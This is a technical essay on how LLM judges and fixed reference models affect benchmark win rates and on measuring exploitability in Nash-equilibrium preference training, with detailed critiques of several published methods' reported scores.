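*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) shows that a judge's consistency within one run is separate from its stability across runs. A judge that picks a random ranking at the start of each run and then follows it never produces a cycle, but its rankings change completely between runs. Across runs, such a judge prefers each option in a pair half the time, so every policy is an equilibrium of the preference game. A high score against one reference can mislead when the judge instead has a fixed cycle and repeats the same contradictory verdicts in every run. The paper tested language models on prioritizing homeless households for housing services and patients for emergency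 care. Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

The studies of benchmark judges only partly settle whether the cycles are noise. Gupta and Kumar call their cycles sparse noise in one place and not random noise in another. They found that reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles did not reliably bring the judges' rankings closer to human ones. But there were so few cycles to remove that this result was likely whether or not they were noise. Three verdicts per pair are also too few to tell, since a judge with no preference gives the same verdict all three times in a quarter of cases.

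Feng and colleagues reran two judges ten times and got almost the same average inconsistency each time, which shows that the rate of contradictions is stable but not that the same contradictions recur. They got a better clue by having the judge write down its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which cut by 11% the number of verdicts that would have to change to make its judgments consistent. Some of the contradictions therefore come from criteria that shift between pairs, much as they did for Tversky's gamblers, and a shift that depends on the pair can produce a stable cycle.

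The strongest evidence for stable cycles in language models comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young's *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled the answers repeatedly. They then tested whether one score per item plus independent noise could produce the results. They rejected this explanation in nearly all cases, and when they held the wording and order fixed, they rejected it for every model and dataset (p < 0.01).

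This test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, so a rejection does not by itself prove a cycle. But the paper also gives an example of a cycle. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. A single judge would then behave like a divided population, whose average preferences can be cyclic even though each ranking is consistent. They estimate that models hold between one and almost five rankings, depending on the model and the task. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings of cities by population, and differing values are a less plausible explanation for a factual question like this. The cause does not matter for exploitability, because taking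 more samples will not average such a cycle away. None of the four tasks involved chatbot answers, so the experiment does not show how often benchmark judges have stable cycles.

Failing to detect cycles does not show that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, makes this point about the usual tests, which assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails, and accepts it only if the data are strong enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of the verdicts. The test then needs about 105 verdicts per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level, and about 420 if the measured win rates are 55%. Studies of whole models can collect that many verdicts by pooling prompts, but studies of single prompts rarely have nearly enough.

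### Opposite cycles can cancel

Pooling prompts makes it easier to show that whole models have transitive win rates, but it can also hide cycles. Suppose a benchmark has two equally common prompts, and models A, B and C each give one fixed answer to each. The judge's preferences form a cycle on the first prompt and the reverse cycle on the second:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
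| **A against B** | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **B against C** | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **C against A** | 100% | 0% | 50% |

All three models score 50% whichever of them is the reference, so the averages show equally good models and no cycle. But A loses every time to a policy that gives C's answer to the first prompt and B's answer to the second, as does B to one that gives A's answer and then C's, and C to one that gives B's answer and then A's. All three models therefore have the maximum exploitability of one half.

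Complete cancellation needs a cycle on every prompt, and Xu and colleagues found cycles on only 4% to 8% of prompts with the better judge. But model-level averages can hide a large exploitability even without cycles. Suppose the judge ranks the three models' answers consistently on every prompt, and each of the six possible rankings applies to one sixth of the prompts. Each model again wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. A policy that always gives the best of the three answers ties with A on the third of prompts where A's answer is best and wins on the rest, so its win rate against A is 83%, counting a tie as half a win. Its win rate against B and C is the same, so each model's exploitability is at least one third.

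The absence of cycles between models does not put an upper limit on exploitability, because a table of win rates compares whole models. The worst-case opponent can use a different model's answer on each prompt, or write a better answer.

Even the leading models on AlpacaEval could lose to an opponent that chooses among different models' answers for each prompt. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4 Turbo clearly lost on the other 28% of prompts, an opponent could use Claude's answers on those prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's own answers on the rest. Counting identical answers as half a win, it would win 64% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and it could win more by also using answers from the other 18 models.

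## What happens when the reference model is changed

If win rates between models followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, every reference model would produce the same ranking, apart from sampling error. Xu and colleagues found that rankings on AlpacaEval change with the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a much larger test using their full table of results for 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0. They ranked the models with each one in turn as the reference, then compared these 22 rankings with a ranking based on every pair.

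### Twenty-two references and five judges

The study used five open-weight judges and 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results gave the full ranking. Chatbot Arena's September 2025 scores gave a human ranking.

The Kendall correlation again measures agreement. It equals 1 − 2D/231 for two rankings that disagree on D of the 231 pairs of models. The table gives the highest, average and lowest correlation among the 22 references.

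| Judge | Full ranking: highest | Average | Lowest (o3) | Human ranking: highest | Average | Lowest (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .957 | .901 | .818 | .581 | .480 | .324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .948 | .884 | .662 | .590 | .510 | .305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .957 | .873 | .766 | .495 | .413 | .200 |
| Qwen3 235B | .965 | .902 | .801 | .505 | .415 | .295 |
| Qwen3 8B | .965 | .904 | .818 | .419 | .343 | .257 |

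OpenAI's o3 is the worst reference for every judge on both measures, although it is the strongest of the 22 models according to DeepSeek-V3. With that judge, the best reference is Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking differs from the full one on 5 of the 231 pairs. The ranking based on o3 differs on 21, and with GPT-OSS 120B as judge it differs on 39. (A summary table in the same paper gives somewhat different extremes, such as .983 and .844 for DeepSeek-V3.)

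The correlations with human rankings are much lower, but the reference model is only partly responsible. When DeepSeek-V3 judges every pair of models, the resulting ranking has a correlation of .495 with Chatbot Arena's, and six of the 22 rankings based on a single reference correlate better than that. Comparing every pair removes the effect of the reference but not the judge's disagreements with people.

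Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. For a given judge, the correlation with the human ranking differs by .181 to .305 between the best and worst references. Between the full rankings of the best and worst judges, it differs by .181. Standard deviations are a fairer comparison, because a range tends to grow with the number of options and there were 22 references but only five judges. The standard deviation is about .07 across judges and between .04 and .07 across references, which supports the claim that the reference matters about as much as the judge, but not that it often matters more.

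### Why extreme references rank models badly

Plotting each reference's correlation against its own rank gives an inverted U, with the best references near the middle. Suppose that a share p of the other models beats the reference on some prompt, and the rest lose to it. Two models chosen at random then get different results with probability of about

2p(1 − p)

This is highest, at one half, when p is one half, and falls to zero when the reference beats every model or loses to all of them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beats every other model, which adds a loss to each of their records and doesn't help distinguish them.

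Arena-Hard's judges also record whether a win is slight or strong, which recovers some of the lost information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a reference's informativeness as how often two models get different verdicts against it, across all prompts and model pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, informativeness is 45.5% for o3, 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick (one of the weakest models), and 61.1% for o3-mini. If the judge recorded only wins and losses, the figure for o3 could not exceed about 17%, because only a third of the prompts could separate any models.

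Informativeness accounts for about 59% of the variation in how well the references reproduce the full ranking. It is better at identifying bad references than at finding the best one. For example, GPT-4.5 has a higher informativeness than Gemma 3 27B (61.0% versus a middling 57.8%) but a lower correlation with the full ranking (.913). An estimate from ten prompts and a few models is enough to flag the worst choices before a full evaluation.

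Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3-mini as its reference for hard prompts. It is the most informative of the 22, and its correlation with the full ranking is .948. The poor results with o3 as the reference therefore show what could go wrong with a different choice, but they aren't evidence that the official reference is bad.

AlpacaEval's choice of reference model looks worse. A smaller replication used its prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best references, each with a correlation of .964, which means one of the 55 model pairs was in the wrong order. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, like the one AlpacaEval 2 uses as its reference, had a correlation of .782, with six pairs in the wrong order. Falcon 40B, a weak model, was the worst reference, with a correlation of .600 and 11 pairs in the wrong order.

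Earlier studies consistently show that very strong references can be a problem, but their evidence for the inverted U is less clear. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tried each of 18 models as the reference. For most strong judges, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell as the reference got stronger. But using a single reasonable reference lowered agreement only slightly. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge on Arena-Hard's prompts, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was .938 when every pair was compared and .928 with GPT-4-0314 as the only reference.

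*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) scored models against a strong reference (GPT-4 Turbo), a middling one (Claude 3 Haiku) and a weak one (Llama 2 70B). The middling reference agreed best with Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of .985 among the top six models, compared with .974 and .976 for the other two. After a correction for answer length, however, the middling reference had the lowest correlation of the three. Llama 3 70B ranked above Claude 3 Opus against the strong and weak references, and below it against the middling one. The gaps between the two models were only 1.4 to 3.9 points on a scale from −100 to 100, so sampling error could explain the changes in order.

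### How many prompts a comparison needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues use a sign test to judge whether model A is better than model B when each has been compared only with the reference. The test ignores prompts where both models get the same verdict and counts how often A gets the better verdict on the rest. If the models are equally good, A should do better on half of those prompts.

Suppose that A really does better on 55% of these informative prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the test needs

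n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 617

informative prompts. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the cutoffs of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%, each multiplied by the standard deviation of a single result, and 0.05 is the edge to detect.

The total number of prompts the sign test needs is 617 divided by the reference's informativeness, which is about 1,372 with o3 (617/0.45) and about 1,012 with o3-mini (617/0.61). Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. A test that also uses the size of the difference between verdicts needs fewer. In simulations based on the study's data, it needed 930 prompts at a typical informativeness of 54%, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

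These figures are for closely matched models. If A does better on 60% of informative prompts, 341 prompts are enough with o3 and 251 with o3-mini. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to reliably detect an edge of about seven points above 50% with o3 and six with o3-mini. The edge counts only informative prompts, so it is not the same as a difference in benchmark scores. With o3, an edge of five points means that A gets the better verdict on 24.75% of all prompts and B on 20.25%.

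Researchers often need to compare similar models, such as successive versions from one training run. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with Chatbot Arena dropped sharply for similar models. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, the Kendall correlation fell by 25 points when they counted only pairs within about 40 Chatbot Arena rating points of each other.

Comparing A and B directly takes 617 verdicts that are not ties. Comparing them through o3 takes 1,372 prompts with two verdicts each, or 2,744 verdicts in all, although a leaderboard can reuse each model's verdicts in many comparisons.

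The indirect test also requires that the model that does better against the reference would win the direct match. When it would not, a larger sample only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

More prompts bring the average reference model closer to the full table. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average correlation with the human ranking nearly matched the full table's at around 600 prompts. The correlation for o3 stayed far below the full table's even with all 750 prompts.

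### Rank agreement and the worst opponent

Developers usually validate these benchmarks by how well they rank models. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that introduced Arena-Hard, reports 89.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena on 20 leading models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues apply a similar standard to reference models, but this standard does not measure distance to equilibrium.

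When every pair of models plays equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by their average win rate. When Gao and colleagues compared every pair, the fit and the plain win rate had identical correlations with Chatbot Arena for all 12 judges. Agreement with the full ranking therefore tests whether win rates against one reference model predict the order of the models' average win rates, whereas exploitability depends on a model's lowest win rate against any opponent.

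In the three-response game, the middle-ranked response, b, would be a perfect reference by the study's standard, because scores against it rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates, with c first, then b, then a. But "always c", which ranks first, loses to response a 80% of the time, and a reader couldn't tell this from either the scores against b or the full ranking.

The best reference for ranking can be a poor one for testing equilibrium. Because o3 beats every other model on about two thirds of the prompts, each of the other 21 can win at most about a third of the time against it, and so has an exploitability of at least about 0.17 under that judge. With Gemma 3 27B as the reference, only the models that lose to it get a lower bound above zero. Both models close to equilibrium and many models far from it should beat a mediocre reference comfortably.

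At least one model beat o3 on each of the remaining 250 or so prompts. An opponent that gave a winning answer on each of those prompts and copied o3 on the others would have a win rate of two thirds if identical answers count as half a win. This suggests that o3's exploitability is also at least 0.17.

However, this calculation picks the winning answers using the same single verdicts that score them. If o3 had a 99% chance of beating each of the 21 answers to a prompt, it would still lose at least one verdict 19% of the time. A reliable estimate would need fresh verdicts on the chosen answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released about 900,000 judgments, which would be a good starting point for choosing the answers.

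They did not design their study to find such opponents, and they assume that transitivity holds at least to some extent. They acknowledge that judges violate it on individual prompts, but expect averaging over hundreds of prompts to give a usable overall ranking. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but violations that cancel out in the average still matter for exploitability.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, provide some support for averaging. They compared all 190 pairs of 20 models on MT-Bench's questions and several paraphrases of each. With GPT-5 as judge, a Bradley-Terry fit predicted held-out comparisons slightly better than each pair's raw win rate did, although two of the eight question categories showed clear signs of a poor fit.

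Questions with more cycles also tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the least cyclic versions of the questions, which reduced the average distance to Chatbot Arena's ranking from .068 to .056 (0 means identical and 1 means reversed). This filter would harm a test of equilibrium because it discards the prompts on which a high score against one reference is most likely to mislead.

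Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding fixed references where possible. A new training method should be compared directly with the method it aims to improve on, and the results should not be used to rank other pairs. With up to three models, testing every pair takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside reference. For a full leaderboard, they recommend a middle-ranked reference, chosen again as the models improve, with its informativeness reported alongside the scores. Fixed references are still common, though. The JudgeArena toolkit, which Lushtaku and colleagues released in August 2026, supports four pairwise benchmarks, all of which use fixed baselines.

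Using several references is a compromise. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the ranking from a single randomly chosen reference had an average correlation of .92 with the full ranking, and that the correlation rose towards 1 as they added references. Extra references can also raise the lower bound on exploitability, but only if the evaluation reports each result separately. Don-Yehiya and colleagues combined the results in one Bradley-Terry fit, which averages a heavy loss to one reference with the wins against the others.

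## How published training results use these scores

Papers on training language models towards an equilibrium usually report win rates against one or two fixed references, and some also report direct matches with rival methods. The table below covers eight such results. Nash-MD comes from Munos and colleagues, and COMAL from Liu and colleagues. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced INPO in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* and ran SPPO for comparison. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and quoted the headline result from its original 2024 paper. DENPO comes from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026), and Best-of-Nash from *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026).

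In the second column, "penalized" means the preference game includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and "original" means it doesn't. If a row has two scores, the first is from AlpacaEval and the second is from Arena-Hard.

| Method | Game | Training oracle | Judge | Reference | Score | Exploitability reported with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalized | Learned preference model | PaLM 2 Large | Starting policy | 94.3–99.0% across all 13 models compared | No |
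| DNO (2024) | Original | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 33% | No |
| SPPO | Original | Pairwise preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4-0314 | 32.8%; 29.2% | No |
| INPO | Penalized | Pairwise preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4-0314 | 42.6%; 37.8% | No |
| COMAL | Original | Average of two reward models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 models | 53.5%; 41.3% | Only for the three-response game |
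| DNO re-implementation (2026) | Original | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 45.3% | No |
| DENPO | Penalized | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4-0314 | 47.9%; 55.1% | No |
| Best-of-Nash | Original | Pairwise preference model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One dataset answer per prompt | 73.5% | No |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, scores 21.2% on Arena-Hard in the INPO paper and 36.4% in the DENPO paper. Both papers use GPT-4-0314 as the reference model, but the INPO paper uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the DENPO paper uses GPT-4o mini. A model trained with INPO scores 37.8% in the INPO paper and 50.8% when Nan and colleagues start from a different model and use GPT-4o mini as the judge.

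A score below 50% sets a lower bound on exploitability. In the length-controlled game, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and an allowed opponent, that bound is about 0.07 for INPO and 0.17 for both SPPO and the 2024 DNO model. These bounds do not contradict the papers, because nobody expected models with seven or eight billion parameters to match GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the authors claim

Most of these papers present benchmark scores as a measure of general quality. Zhang and colleagues say they emphasize AlpacaEval because it correlates highly with Chatbot Arena. Nan and colleagues call their four scores "chat-quality metrics". Liu and colleagues group AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge as a "sanity check" that training has not damaged the model. Tsai and colleagues found that their model's answers beat the teacher's more often as training went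 on, but they warn that this does not test whether the model has reached an equilibrium.

One fixed-reference score can mislead even as a measure of general quality. INPO's eight-billion-parameter model scores higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, 42.6% to 40.5%, but much lower on Arena-Hard, 37.8% to 60.4%. The two benchmarks use different prompts as well as different references, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reference.

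The INPO paper makes a stronger claim, that its scores demonstrate the importance of going beyond the Bradley-Terry model. Training with a pairwise preference model instead of a Bradley-Terry reward model raised INPO's AlpacaEval score from 37.6% to 42.6% and its Arena-Hard score from 34.7% to 37.8%. But the preference model also does better on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better answer, so it may simply have provided more accurate training labels. Iterative DPO, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model, gained more than INPO from the switch on Arena-Hard, rising from 24.2% to 29.6%, but gained only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval. Neither result shows whether cyclic preferences contributed to the improvement.

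Zhang and colleagues also tried INPO without the penalty, so that it targeted the von Neumann winner. The scores fell slightly, from 42.6% to 41.6% on AlpacaEval and from 37.8% to 36.5% on Arena-Hard. These differences are too small to show that the penalty helped, but they are no evidence that targeting the von Neumann winner raises a score against a fixed reference.

### What the convergence theorems add

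Several papers prove upper bounds on the duality gap, which could in principle make up for the missing measurements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give bounds with explicit constants in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Their method, ONPO (optimistic Nash policy optimization), drops the penalty and makes two updates per iteration, one of which uses the previous iteration's win rates as a prediction of the next ones.

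For ordinary self-play, the bound on the duality gap of the average policy after T iterations is 4√D/√T, where D is the largest divergence any allowed policy can have from the starting policy. For ONPO, it is 4√D/T. A duality gap can never exceed one, so the bound for ordinary self-play gives no information until T is greater than 16D.

The divergence D is large for language models. It was about 208 in the earlier example of a policy that always gives one 300-token answer. At that value, ordinary self-play would need more than 3,300 iterations before its bound became informative, and ONPO would need 58. INPO's experiments ran for three. The bounds also apply to the average of all policies in a run, but ONPO outputs the last one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this last policy may not converge in the game without a penalty.

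The ONPO paper's headline results are relative gains on AlpacaEval over the strongest rival method, 21.2% when training starts from Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% from Llama 3 8B. If the rival's score were 40%, a relative gain of 9.9% would be about four points. That gain would not measure how much the duality gap had shrunk.

Multiplayer Nash optimization, another recent method, trains a model against several opponents, which can include its earlier versions. The target can stay the same. Suppose each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. If all players use π* and one switches to π, that player's payoff is P(π ≻ π*). All players using π* is therefore an equilibrium only if no policy beats π* more than half the time, which makes π* a von Neumann winner. Testing π* against one reference leaves the same questions open.

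By contrast, Nan and colleagues prove that in a game they construct, INPO's duality gap, measured in the penalized game, stays above a constant throughout training unless INPO uses on the order of exp(1/(4β)) samples, where β is the penalty weight. In their main INPO experiment β is 0.0025, which gives about 10⁴³ samples. With the same β, INPO raised Llama 3's AlpacaEval score from 28.6% to 45.8%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

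The theorem concerns a specially built game, so it does not show that the trained Llama model is far from equilibrium. The difficulty it identifies is still relevant to benchmarks, because training mostly uses responses sampled from the current policy and can improve those responses while missing a rare one that would beat them. A win rate against a fixed reference model reveals this weakness only if the reference happens to give such a response.

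DENPO, the paper's practical remedy, adds training samples chosen to explore other opponents and a term that keeps updates stable. Each configuration had three training runs, which is unusual in this literature. At INPO's best step size, INPO scored 50.8% on Arena-Hard and DENPO scored 50.7%. With steps eight times as large, INPO fell to 17.7% while DENPO rose to 55.1%. This is good evidence that DENPO makes training more stable, but the experiment could not test the effect of preference cycles, because the training oracle was a reward model that scores each answer separately and so cannot produce them.

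### COMAL with GPT-4 as the judge

COMAL beat every rival in direct matches under its training oracle. With GPT-4 as the judge and a fixed reference, Liu and colleagues report less consistent results, in percent:

| Model | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 48.6 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 54.3 |
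| IPO | 48.7 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 53.2 |
| INPO | 51.6 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| Iter-IPO | 50.6 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| COMAL | 53.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

With Llama, COMAL trails Iter-IPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose "setup does not fully align with COMAL's objective", according to the COMAL paper. The paper's other explanation is that it compared Iter-IPO's best checkpoint with COMAL's last. That fits Llama, on which Iter-IPO deteriorated late in training. It fits Qwen less well, since training remained stable there and Iter-IPO still scored higher on both benchmarks.

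Sampling error alone may explain the benchmark differences between COMAL and Iter-IPO. COMAL leads in one column and trails in three, and none of the four differences exceeds about 1.2 standard errors if the evaluations are independent. The benchmark scores therefore don't show which method is better, even though COMAL won 60% of their direct matches with Llama and 57% with Qwen.

The benchmark evaluation also differed from the direct matches in both judge and opponent, using GPT-4 instead of the training oracle and a fixed model instead of the rival model. COMAL's advantage could have shrunk because comparison with a single reference doesn't show it or because GPT-4's preferences differ from the oracle's. Having GPT-4 judge direct matches between COMAL and Iter-IPO would help separate these explanations.

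### Rising scores in Inference-Time Nash Alignment

Hosseini and colleagues draw an unusually direct link between a fixed-reference score and closeness to equilibrium. Their Best-of-Nash method leaves the language model unchanged and does its work when a prompt arrives:

1. The model samples N answers.
2. A preference model estimates the win rate for every pair of answers.
3. A linear program finds the equilibrium of the resulting N-by-N game.
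4. The method returns an answer drawn from the equilibrium mixture.

When N is one, this is the ordinary model. The main experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a preference model of the same size, on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each answer with a fixed answer from the dataset, once in each order. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a draw.

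On TLDR, a summarization dataset, the score rose steadily from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. It rose more on the other two datasets, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Hosseini and colleagues interpret the rise on TLDR as confirmation that more samples bring Best-of-Nash closer to the equilibrium.

The score is evidence of this only if it rises as exploitability falls, but in the three-response game both can fall together. Suppose the model gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the fixed answer is a, and the preference model is exact. With one sample, the score is 61%, and exploitability is 0.14 because the model wins only 36% of the time against c. With 64 samples, the pool almost certainly contains all three responses, so Best-of-Nash gives the von Neumann winner. Exploitability falls almost to zero, and the score falls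 to 50%.

The score can also rise while exploitability barely changes. Suppose the judge ranks all answers without ties and more sampling keeps producing better ones. Best-of-Nash then returns the best answer in its pool. Against a fixed answer of median quality, its win rate is 50% with one sample and almost 100% with 64. But the best of 6,400 answers still beats the best of 64 about 99% of the time, so exploitability stays close to one half.

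Hosseini and colleagues prove an upper bound on the duality gap that depends on the preference model's error and the probability of the model's least likely answer. But with 64 samples, their conditions give a bound below one only if every possible answer has a probability of at least about 21%, so the model can have at most four possible answers to a prompt.

A simpler explanation for the rising score is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, which the preference model can identify. An appendix to the paper tests Borda Best-of-N, which only searches the pool for a good answer. It uses the same preference model and compares the same pairs, but returns the single answer with the highest average win rate against the rest of the pool instead of computing an equilibrium.

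| Dataset | One sample | Borda Best-of-N | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

On TLDR, Borda selection gains 9.6 points and Best-of-Nash gains 10.6. To find out why the methods are so close, Hosseini and colleagues checked pools of 64 answers and found that the Borda choice beat every other answer in 73.8% of them. The equilibrium of such a pool is to give that answer every time, so both methods return the same one. They argue that this agreement comes from the data and does not make the equilibrium calculation redundant, because Borda selection has no guarantee on the remaining pools.

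That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it does not make the score good evidence of equilibrium, because the score rises almost as much under a rule that ignores equilibrium. The useful evidence would come from the 26.2% of pools where the two methods can differ. If that share applies to TLDR, the one-point average lead amounts to about four points on those pools, and the experiment has only 100 prompts to establish it. An answer that beats the other 63 in its pool may also lose to the next one the model samples.

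Their other comparisons leave the same ambiguity. A DPO model that was not trained to reach an equilibrium scored about as well as Best-of-Nash on TLDR. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 samples, Best-of-Nash scored 68.0% and selection by a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 64.0%. Both selectors used the same base network and training data, so this is a careful comparison of reward and preference models. But without a Borda result for the same test, it does not show how much of the four-point lead came from solving the game.

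Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with Nash-MD. Its score on HelpSteer2 rose from 34.2% to 41.5%, but its share of outright wins rose only from 13% to 14%. Most of the gain came from losses that turned into draws. A draw is a prompt where the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers. Best-of-Nash raised the share of wins to 29% and the score to 50.5%. Nash Mirror Descent, which is faster, scored higher still, at 52.0%, even though it only approximates the same equilibrium.

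The 64-answer tables contain most of the data for a better check. One could solve the game for 8, 16 and 32 of the answers, then test each solution against the same 32 held-out answers. If the strongest held-out answer won less often as the pool grew, that would be direct evidence of lower exploitability under the preference model, at least against answers the language model is likely to produce.

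### Direct Nash Optimization against two opponents

Tsai and colleagues scored the same models against two references, which shows how much the conclusions depend on the opponent. In each of their three DNO iterations, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them along with its own answer. The model was then trained on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. Offline DPO instead used a fixed set of older answers.

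The table gives length-controlled win rates, then raw win rates, for the models based on Llama 3.1 8B and for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o judged every comparison. The last column shows how often GPT-4o would beat GPT-4-0613, as predicted from each row by the Bradley-Terry subtraction rule.

| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Implied win rate of GPT-4o over GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71 / 35.51 | 49.64 / 62.19 | 68 / 75 |
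| Offline DPO | 37.02 / 37.58 | 66.40 / 54.12 | 77 / 66 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 39.01 / 43.04 | 61.44 / 68.45 | 71 / 74 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 41.57 / 44.66 | 64.87 / 71.37 | 72 / 76 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 45.32 / 48.26 | 70.18 / 74.60 | 74 / 76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.40 / 39.94 | 55.23 / 67.64 | 64 / 76 |

With length control, offline DPO scores below the first two DNO iterations against GPT-4o but above them against GPT-4-0613. A developer using only GPT-4-0613 as the reference would conclude that two rounds of equilibrium training had achieved less than offline DPO. Without length control, offline DPO scores well below every DNO iteration against both references.

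Against GPT-4-0613, the length adjustment lowers the starting model's score by 12.6 points and raises offline DPO's by 12.3, which is odd because their answers have nearly the same average length (2,237 and 2,173 characters). The lengths could still differ on individual prompts, but the 66.40% figure is weak evidence for any claim about the two methods.

The raw scores also contain a reversal. Offline DPO scores 2.1 points higher than the starting model against GPT-4o, which could be chance, but 8.1 points lower against GPT-4-0613, which is more than three standard errors. The same anomaly appears in the last column, where five of the six raw predictions lie between 74% and 76%, as they should if one score per model explained the results, but offline DPO's is 66%. This anomaly does not by itself show a cycle.

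Whether Mistral 7B appeared to improve between the second and third iterations depended on the reference model. Its raw win rate against GPT-4o rose from 13.5% to 18.5%, while its win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell from 40.2% to 37.9%. The rise is probably real, but the fall could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the improvement against GPT-4o did not carry over to GPT-4-0613.

After three iterations, the Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. That record is statistically indistinguishable from an even match, and many exploitable policies could also draw even with GPT-4o. The trained model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B against both references. Tsai and colleagues note that they never compared the trained model with Llama 3.1 70B directly, and they call the result a benchmark comparison, not a ranking.

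They also acknowledge that they trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They note that none of the experiments tested cyclic preferences or evaluated the average of the successive policies, which is the policy that DNO's convergence guarantee covers.

GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and one of the opponents, so part of the improvement may come from answers that resemble its own. In a separate set of runs, leaving GPT-4o's answers out of the training candidates lowered the final length-controlled score against GPT-4o from 43.9% to 37.0%, though the raw score fell by less than a point. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the length-controlled gain over the starting model was 8.4 points instead of 13.6. GPT-4o was still the judge, so the larger gain with its ratings could mean either that they were better or that they taught the model to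 write answers GPT-4o prefers.

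## When the judge's preferences differ from people's

Equilibrium is relative to a preference function. The training oracle, the benchmark judge and a group of people each define a different game over the same responses, and a policy that no other policy can beat in one game may lose badly in another. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both training oracle and judge, which brings the preferences used in training and evaluation closer, but both may still differ from what people prefer.

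### One reversed preference

Suppose the three-response game represents people's true preferences, but the training oracle reverses only the preference between a and c, and the benchmark judge reverses only the preference between b and c.

| Game | b against a | c against b | a against c | Von Neumann winner | Exploitability of "always c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training oracle | 90% | 90% | 20% | Always c | 0 |
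| Benchmark judge | 90% | 10% | 80% | Always b | 0.4 |
| People | 90% | 90% | 80% | Mixture (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | 0.3 |

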